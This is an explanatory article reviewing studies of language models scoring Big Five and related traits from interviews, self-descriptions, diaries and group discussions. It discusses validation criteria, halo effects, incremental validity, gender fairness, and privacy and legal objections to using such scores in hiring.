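People sometimes tell an interviewer that they are introverts or that they worry too much. A model can turn these remarks into trait scores without inferring anything from how people talk or what they do. This is fine if the goal is only to replace the questionnaire, but the scores' correlation with self-report is then weak evidence that the model can recognize personality, because the person has effectively answered the same question twice.

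The interviewer in Park and colleagues' study invited this kind of answer by asking people how they had been feeling over the past year, whether they struggled with depression or anxiety, and how their stress and worry had changed. The BFI's neuroticism items include being depressed and worrying a lot, and GPT-4o agreed most closely with self-report on neuroticism, at .68. The researchers removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview, but they did not check the BFI for overlap in the same way.

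Each participant also wrote a paragraph introducing themselves to a stranger, including something about their personality. Using only this paragraph, Claude Opus 5.5 had average errors of .68 points for extraversion and .53 for openness, compared with .67 and .51 using the two-hour interview. Neither difference was statistically significant. The interview reduced the error for neuroticism from .75 to .62, and also reduced it for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Participants wrote the paragraph after completing the questionnaire, which may have influenced what they mentioned.

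Researchers could measure the effect of self-description by deleting people's statements about themselves from the transcripts and scoring the transcripts again. A large drop in the correlation would mean the model had mostly been repeating those statements.

### Traits that others can see

Funder's realistic accuracy model divides personality judgment into four steps, which W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up* lists as relevance, availability, detection and utilization. The person has to do something relevant to the trait where the judge can observe it, and the judge has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A failure at any step can make the judgment inaccurate. If the transcript is fixed, a stronger language model can improve only detection and utilization. Better interview questions can improve relevance and availability, which fits the large effect of changing a chatbot's instructions.

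Traits differ in how often they pass all four steps. People reveal extraversion whenever they are with others, but may reveal anxiety only under pressure. *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* attributes strangers' poor judgments of neuroticism to the situations they usually see people in. To test this, the researchers filmed 50 people in a socially stressful situation and in three situations less relevant to the trait, then had separate groups of strangers judge them.

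Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others judge them on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism. Others should be more accurate on traits where one end is much more flattering than the other, such as intelligence, because people have more reason to misjudge themselves on those traits.

If Vazire is right, the objection to self-report is much stronger for some traits than for others. Self-report is a relatively good standard for neuroticism, so its flaws do little to explain GPT-4.1 mini's correlation of .07 on that trait, especially since the Kent State interviews were about stressful events. When a model disagrees with self-reported agreeableness, the result is harder to interpret, because few people want to think of themselves as cold or selfish. Extraversion is easy to observe, and people see it as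 neither especially good nor especially bad. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites earlier research in which different raters agreed more closely on such traits, so a model that disagrees with a person's rating of their own extraversion would probably disagree with their friends' ratings too.

### Friends, recordings and a third opinion

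Funder's textbook describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances' judgments predicted behaviour more accurately than self-judgments in nearly every comparison. For instance, acquaintances' ratings of assertiveness were more closely related than self-ratings to how assertively people later behaved in a laboratory. But friends see only some sides of a person, and participants usually choose which friends rate them.

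Observed behaviour is a standard of comparison that does not rely on anyone's opinion of the person. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) compared people's beliefs about how they typically behave with audio recordings from their daily lives. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl) likewise tested self-ratings and other people's ratings against daily behaviour. Audio can show how much someone talks but not how much they worry, and a few days of recordings are only a sample of passing states. Researchers also have to decide which behaviour counts as evidence of which trait.

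No single criterion is good enough for every trait. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton), Funder recommends gathering all the information that might help determine whether a judgment is valid, while accepting that the answer will remain uncertain. The study of strangers judging neuroticism followed this approach by combining self-reports with reports from people who knew the participants.

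A third measure can also help to locate the fault when a model disagrees with self-report. Suppose the model, the person and a friend each judge the same trait, and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their correlations with the trait itself, so

model's correlation with the trait = √(model–self r × model–friend r / self–friend r)

The same formula works for self-report if the labels are swapped. The table gives two invented cases.

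| | Model–self r | Model–friend r | Self–friend r | Model's r with the trait | Self-report's r with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | .30 | .30 | .45 | .45 | .67 |
| Case 2 | .30 | .45 | .30 | .67 | .45 |

A model can correlate at .30 with self-report whether the model or the questionnaire is the weaker measure. Researchers who have only self-report to compare the model with could not tell which is weaker.

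The calculation makes the model look better than it is if the model's errors are related to the person's own, as they may be when it scores someone's account of themselves. Using recordings of behaviour, or conversations in which other people do most of the describing, would reduce this problem.

### Public reputation

Reputation is another possible criterion, and it produced some of the highest correlations in the field. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4 with 600 human raters on 226 public figures, using a ten-item questionnaire. ChatGPT-4 received only a name and one statement at a time, such as that the person is "extraverted, enthusiastic", and predicted how far most people would agree. Correlations between its scores and the average human ratings ranged from .76 for openness to .87 for agreeableness.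 Those for ChatGPT-3.5 ranged from .25 to .77.

ChatGPT-4's scores also matched the average ratings more closely than individual raters did, at .56 to .66. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one rater's score contains a lot of personal opinion, which cancels out when researchers average many raters. ChatGPT-4 learned from text by huge numbers of people, so its answers may already have been close to an average opinion.

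The main limitation is that ChatGPT-4's training data included news stories, encyclopedia articles and posts about these people, many of which describe their personalities outright. The model could therefore have reproduced their reputations without judging any evidence. Cao and Kosinski raise this possibility, and they found that agreement was slightly higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had more views (r = .15). Reputations can also be wrong, and the raters knew most of these people only through the media.

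Cao and Kosinski suggest that researchers could apply the method to people absent from the training data by giving the model text written by or about them, but they did not test this. Testing the method on a celebrity's interview with the name removed would not be a fair substitute, since a model may recognize the speaker from the events described.

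## Separating traits, predicting outcomes and treating groups alike

Even if a model's agreeableness scores match a flawless measure of agreeableness fairly well, they may not be specific to that trait. The model may be scoring how good an impression people make in general, in which case its scores would also match their conscientiousness. Agreement with a questionnaire also doesn't show that the scores predict what people do, or that the errors are equal for men and women. Correlation, average error and kappa can't reveal these problems if researchers calculate them for one trait at a time across the whole sample.

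### One impression, several scores

Suppose Scorer D reads an interview, forms a single favourable or unfavourable impression of the speaker, and gives nearly the same score for every trait. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The table shows invented correlations for three traits measured by two methods, following Campbell and Fiske's design.

| | Self-report: agreeableness | Self-report: conscientiousness | Self-report: emotional stability | Scorer D: agreeableness | Scorer D: conscientiousness |
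|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: conscientiousness | .30 | | | | |
| Self-report: emotional stability | .30 | .30 | | | |
| Scorer D: agreeableness | .38 | .38 | .38 | | |
| Scorer D: conscientiousness | .38 | .38 | .38 | .90 | |
| Scorer D: emotional stability | .38 | .38 | .38 | .90 | .90 |

Scorer D's ratings correlate at .38 with self-report on every trait, which is better than most zero-shot results on free text. But its agreeableness ratings correlate just as strongly with self-reported conscientiousness and emotional stability. Self-reported agreeableness correlates at .30 with each of those traits, so if the ratings reflected only agreeableness, the two correlations would be about .11 (.38 × .30).

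Yang and Li describe how direct scoring could produce such an impression. In their picture task, a speaker might sound warm about a character they like, dutiful about an ideal role at work, and critical of a character they dislike. A model that gives one score per trait has to estimate how much of this reflects the speaker's own personality, and it may merge everything into a general judgment.

### Job interviews with a chatbot

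*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, contains enough correlations to check for a halo in real data. A chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults in the United States 15 questions about how they had behaved at work, three for each trait. Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, scored each typed answer zero-shot, using written descriptions of low and high answers. Three trained people scored the same answers. The participants also completed the BFI-2, which the researchers reworded for the working adults to describe behaviour at work.

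The table gives the correlations between the working adults' self-report scores and Llama's scores.

| Self-report | Llama: extraversion | Llama: agreeableness | Llama: conscientiousness | Llama: emotional stability | Llama: openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .30 | .34 | .09 | −.11 | .10 |
| Agreeableness | .22 | .40 | .16 | .11 | .07 |
| Conscientiousness | .09 | .30 | .12 | .09 | −.01 |
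| Emotional stability | .20 | .41 | .18 | .11 | .03 |
| Openness | .23 | .22 | .08 | −.06 | .18 |

Llama's agreeableness score has the highest convergent correlation, .40, but it correlates at .41 with self-reported emotional stability and at .34 with extraversion. Across the table, the average correlation is .22 between matching traits and .14 between different traits. Among the students, the averages are .20 and .11. Llama's scores therefore contain only a little information about particular traits.

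The questionnaire is partly responsible. The working adults' self-reported agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at .82, so a scorer could hardly match one without matching the other. Llama's five trait scores correlated with one another at .49 on average, slightly less than the self-report scores (.56). Since Llama scored different answers for each trait, the overlap in its scores must come from something common to all of a person's answers. That could be a real similarity between the traits, or the length and fluency of the answers.

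Sylvara and colleagues report an average convergent correlation of .40 for the students and .43 for the working adults. These averages cover four sets of scores: self-report, human ratings, Llama's ratings, and the predictions of a program trained on the human ratings. Half of the comparisons are between two scorings of the same typed answers, and these average .62 for the students and .71 for the working adults. The comparisons with self-report average only .19 and .15. Llama's ratings of the answers closely matched the human ratings, but the answers contained little about how people saw themselves. The answers averaged 48 words, compared with 166 in an earlier study in which people answered the same questions aloud to human interviewers.

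### Group discussions

Behaviour in front of other people might be better evidence than typed answers. In assessment centres, which some employers use to select staff, trained assessors watch candidates do simulated work tasks. *From Tasks to Traits* (*International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, August 2026) used recordings of 363 people in short online group discussions. Software transcribed the speech and identified who was talking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each person on the Big Five, narcissism and intelligence.

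| Trait | Correlation with the person's own test score |
|---|---|
| Openness, intelligence | .20 |
| Narcissism, extraversion, agreeableness | .12 to .16 |
| Emotional stability, conscientiousness | .07 to .11 |

All the correlations except the one for conscientiousness were above chance. The scores averaged over several runs were fairly consistent, with ICCs of .75 to .92. If each average covers four runs, as the notation suggests, a single run would have an ICC of about .43 to .74.

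Eight trained people rated 100 of the transcripts, with four raters per transcript, and for most traits their ratings agreed with the tests less closely than Gemini's did. The article calls Gemini's agreement only "descriptively" higher, which is sensible because a correlation from 100 people is uncertain by about .2 either way. Still, the human result suggests that a few minutes of discussion don't reveal much about personality. The article describes its correlations as a likely lower bound on what richer material would allow.

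Gemini's scores also separated the traits poorly, and they had adverse impact by gender, meaning that selecting people on them would favour one gender. They depended on how much people said and how clearly. The article concludes that the scores are insufficient for selection on their own, but that they cost almost nothing and could be one source among several.

### Questions written for another purpose

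*The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, tested whether models can measure traits from answers to questions about something else. Language models and older trained programs scored 133 transcripts from a chatbot that had asked people about their vocational interests. They scored the transcripts for personality, intellect and emotional intelligence. For personality and intellect, the scores agreed with self-report and separated the traits about as well as scores from purpose-written questions, and sometimes better. If the scores depended on what people said about their traits, the questions should have mattered more. The language models also did better than the older programs at inferring emotional intelligence and at separating the traits.

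Personality may show in almost anything people say about themselves, or the questions may have been relevant after all. Someone who explains why they would love to design stage sets, or would hate to sell insurance, is revealing something about their openness or extraversion. The scores could also reflect general features of a person's writing, such as vocabulary or effort, which would be present whatever the topic. Li's finding that the scores separated the traits as well as usual counts against this, but such scores do not usually separate traits very well. In a sample of 133, a correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from .14 to .45, so the study could also have missed fairly large differences between the two kinds of question.

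Li's result seems to conflict with the advantage that Chawota and colleagues found for trait-specific writing prompts. The two are compatible if a question's value depends on how much it gets people to reveal about themselves, whatever its stated topic. A question about careers may get people to reveal more than a vague invitation to write.

Li's result means that people may not be able to tell from the questions what is being measured. An applicant who describes the kinds of work they prefer could receive a score for neuroticism.

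### Do the scores add anything to the questionnaire?

An employer or researcher who already has questionnaire scores needs to know whether the model's scores improve predictions. This is incremental validity. Researchers test it by predicting an outcome from the questionnaire score, then adding the model's score and checking how much R-squared rises. Let a be the questionnaire's correlation with the outcome, b the model's correlation with the outcome, and c the correlation between the model and the questionnaire. The rise is

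(b − ac)² / (1 − c²)

In the chatbot study, students' self-reported conscientiousness correlated at .26 with how often they reported helping out beyond their duties at work. Llama's conscientiousness scores also correlated at .26 with this outcome, and at .20 with self-reported conscientiousness. Adding Llama's scores to self-report therefore raises R-squared by (.26 − .052)²/.96 = .045, from .07 to .11, and the multiple correlation from .26 to .34.

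If Llama's scores had correlated at .90 with self-report instead of .20, the rise would have been only .004. A model that reproduces the questionnaire closely adds little to it. A high correlation therefore suits a researcher who wants to replace the questionnaire, while a low one suits a researcher who wants to supplement it, but only if the rest of the score predicts something.

Sylvara and colleagues tested Llama's scores for five traits against six outcomes in both samples, a total of 60 tests. Nine showed a significant improvement over the matching self-report score, when about three would be expected by chance. In those nine, R-squared rose by .04 to .08. Only the improvement in predicting helping at work from Llama's agreeableness scores appeared in both samples, at .04 among students and .08 among working adults. Llama's scores did not improve the prediction of job performance in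 either sample.

Even the repeated result is weaker than it looks, because the traits overlap. Each test compared Llama's score with self-report on only one trait. Among the working adults, self-reported extraversion was the best questionnaire predictor of helping (.48), and Llama's agreeableness score correlated at .34 with self-reported extraversion. The score could therefore improve on self-reported agreeableness partly because it also reflects extraversion, which the employer would already know from the same questionnaire. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the improvement shrinks to about .02 for students (not significant) and about .04 for working adults (barely significant) when Llama's score is added to all five self-report scores together.

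The outcomes, including job performance, were also self-reported. Among the working adults, those who reported more helping also reported more misconduct, such as ignoring colleagues (r = .26). Some may have chosen higher frequencies for everything. Supervisors' ratings would be a better test, and the researchers recommend them.

In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) gave 159 job candidates and other professionals, mainly from Serbia and Montenegro, a questionnaire and a chatbot interview with one open question for each facet of each trait. The chatbot's scores seemed less affected than the questionnaire's by people's wish to look good, which is an advantage when a job is at stake. The two sets of scores agreed reasonably well for extraversion and conscientiousness but not for the other three traits, and the chatbot's scores did not significantly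 predict real-world outcomes. Being less affected by the wish to look good doesn't make scores useful by itself, since random scores would be unaffected too.

A 2023 study of undergraduates, described by Dukanovic and Krpan, provides better evidence. Scores inferred from chatbot conversations improved on self-report in predicting grades and classmates' ratings of how well students had adjusted to college. Neither outcome depended on the students' opinions of themselves. But better prediction doesn't show that the scores measure the traits they are named after. A "conscientiousness" score that partly reflected verbal skill could also improve the prediction of grades.

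### Diaries and clinical interviews

In the follow-up study of video diaries, Ringwald and colleagues tested more directly whether models can tell problems apart. They studied five domains: negative emotion, detachment, disinhibition, antagonism and anankastia (excessive rigidity and self-control). In all five, the averaged model scores correlated more strongly with the matching daily self-report than with any other. This was true of differences between people and of one person's changes from day to day, where matching scores correlated at .28 on average. A single impression of how distressed someone sounded could not have produced that pattern.

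The models separated the traits less well when the researchers compared their scores with other measures. Some of the highest correlations with the questionnaire from the start of the study were between different domains. The models' scores for negative emotion correlated at .54 with ratings of it from a clinical interview. Their disinhibition scores correlated at .32 with the interview ratings of disinhibition, but at .50 with those of negative emotion. The disinhibition scores did not correlate significantly with harmful substance use (.18), although impulsive people might be expected to have more of it. Antagonism scores correlated at less than .15 with the interview ratings of antagonism and at .36 with those of negative emotion. These scores seem to reflect a good deal of general distress.

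People's own daily reports did no better on antagonism and anankastia, correlating with the interviews at less than .12. Ringwald and colleagues therefore attribute the mismatch to differences between the methods rather than to the models. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the problem lay in the diaries or the interviews.

They also correlated the models' scores and the self-reports in each domain with 48 other measures, such as attachment style and interpersonal problems, and compared the two patterns of correlations. The patterns were most alike for negative emotion and least alike for antagonism and anankastia. People whom the models scored as antagonistic were more agreeable and less narcissistic than people who reported being antagonistic, perhaps because few people volunteer stories about their own bad behaviour. Neither this comparison nor Wright and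 colleagues' finding that Big Five scores from diaries predicted mental health outcomes shows how much a model's scores add to a questionnaire's predictions (incremental validity).

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 685 recorded interviews

*Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews* was an early test of chat models in a hiring setting, and it also compared how the models treated different groups. The 685 participants applied for a fictional management traineeship by recording answers to eight questions, four about extraversion and four about conscientiousness. Four trained observers watched each recording and rated the applicant, who also completed a questionnaire. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored the transcripts.

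GPT-4's scores agreed much more closely with the observers' ratings than with the applicants' self-reports. For extraversion, R-squared was .53 against the observers' ratings and .18 against self-report. For conscientiousness, the figures were .11 and below zero, respectively. The conscientiousness result depended heavily on the prompt. R-squared against the observers' ratings was about .41 when the prompt specified which facet each question concerned and about zero when it did not.

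The table gives correlations between two sets of scores from the same model. "Same transcript" means the model was run twice on one transcript, and "new interview" means the second scores came from a repeat interview, which 145 people gave 7 to 24 months after the first.

| Model | Comparison | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Interview performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Same transcript | .68 | .48 | .75 |
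| GPT-3.5 | New interview | .48 | .19 | .78 |
| GPT-4 | Same transcript | .79 | .61 | .83 |
| GPT-4 | New interview | .59 | .39 | .85 |

The researchers cite .80 as the recommended minimum for selecting staff, and neither model reached it for a personality trait. Both models were more consistent about interview performance, but R-squared against professional recruiters' ratings was negative, partly because the models gave many applicants high scores. They also ranked applicants poorly. When the researchers simulated choosing fewer than 10 applicants, less than 10% of the models' choices matched the recruiters'. The overlap passed 50% only when more than 200 of the 685 applicants were chosen, and choosing 200 at random would already match about 29%.

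Both models are now very old. Research on such interviews has since advanced less than the models have. *Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (2026) describes a new system that performs about as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Equal correlations, unequal errors

A model can rank people equally well within two groups and still be unfair to one of them. In this invented example, a model scores three women and three men, and the two groups have the same set of self-report scores.

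| Self-report | Model's score, women | Model's score, men |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The correlation is 1 for the women and 1 for the men, because each column rises in a straight line. But the model gives every man half a point less than a woman with the same self-report score. If an employer interviews everyone the model scores at 3 or higher, two of the women get an interview and only one of the men. The correlation for all six people together is still .85, so readers of a study that reported only that figure would not see the problem. Peters and Matz's results for men and women on Facebook may be an example of this problem. Researchers can detect a constant error by reporting the average signed error for each group.

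Equal average scores don't prove that a model is fair, either. Scorer B gives everyone a 3, so men and women always have the same average. If the women in a sample are more conscientious, Scorer B underrates them compared with the men. A fairness check has to compare the gap between groups in the model's scores with the gap in the criterion.

The study of 685 applicants made this comparison. The table shows how far women's average was above men's, in standard deviations.

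| Source of the scores | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | .10 | .42 |
| Trained observers | .31 | .48 |
| GPT-3.5 | .37 | .31 |
| GPT-4 | .31 | .40 |
| Program trained on the interviews | .44 | .68 |

For extraversion, GPT-3.5 and the observers both showed a significantly larger gap than self-report did. GPT-4's gap was the same size as the observers' but did not differ significantly from that of either human source. A difference of this size matters most near the top of the ranking. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and an employer takes the top 10%. With a gap of .10, about 10.9% of women and 9.1% of men would be selected, compared with 13.2% and 6.8% with a gap of .37.

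Whether the larger gap is an error depends on the criterion. GPT-3.5 overrated women's extraversion relative to men's when compared with self-report, but it was about right when compared with the observers' ratings, though the observers may have shared the same stereotype. The models avoided one human bias because they read only transcripts and couldn't see anyone's face. Observers gave higher extraversion ratings to attractive applicants (r = .25), while the correlations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were .10 and .12, close to the .12 for self-report.

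### The dispute over practical use

Supporters of limited use mainly argue that it would save effort. Sylvara and colleagues argue that automated scoring, used alongside existing methods, would let organizations evaluate more applicants with less work. Ringwald and colleagues see the greatest benefit in research. A one-minute recording is much less of a burden than their 81-item daily survey, and models could score old recordings for traits that nobody measured at the time. They also think models could screen for mental health problems using conversations that already take place in clinics.

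These proposals don't require very accurate scores for individuals. In a study of thousands of people, a weak but unbiased measure can still show how a trait relates to something else. A screening tool can also be useful if it doesn't miss too many people who need help and a clinician follows up the results.

One argument against using models' personality scores in hiring is that personality tests themselves may predict job performance poorly. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* reports that a 1965 review found little evidence that such tests predicted job performance and called their use "difficult to advocate, with a clear conscience". Psychologists became less sceptical after the Big Five became popular in the 1990s, but the tests still predict performance only modestly. Dukanovic and Krpan cite a review in which conscientiousness questionnaires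 correlated at .31 with sales performance, after statistical corrections. If a model's scores correlate at .3 with the questionnaire and contain nothing else relevant to sales, they would correlate with sales performance at only .3 × .31, or about .09.

Härtel warned against judging applicants from their LinkedIn profiles because Copilot was inconsistent and because its scores separated the traits poorly. The scores also had adverse impacts on demographic groups, so using them could lead to unfair treatment.

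Other objections would apply even to accurate scores. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026) argue that employers can harm applicants' privacy by inferring traits from legitimately obtained application materials, and they list discrimination and stereotyping among the possible results. Li's finding strengthens the privacy objection, because applicants can't easily withhold a trait that shows in answers about something else.

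The law also limits how employers can use such scores. In February 2026, a Reddit user claimed that a job interviewer had told them to have ChatGPT analyse their behavioural tendencies from their past conversations. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Your ChatGPT history as a hiring test?* (2026) called this "a hard no". American employers may use personality tests, but the Americans with Disabilities Act bars them from requiring medical examinations or asking about disabilities before making a conditional job offer. Using a model to score emotional stability from free conversation could come close to either, given how well the diary scores for negative emotion matched clinical interviews.

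Ringwald and colleagues, who developed the diary method, are cautious about using it for diagnosis. They could not test whether the models were biased against any demographic or cultural group, and they did not test people in acute psychiatric crisis. They warn that models might treat behaviour that is normal in one culture as a symptom, that scores might change when a company updates its model, and that sensitive information might leak into training data. They want these questions answered before clinics adopt the method, and they expect it to need human oversight for the foreseeable future.
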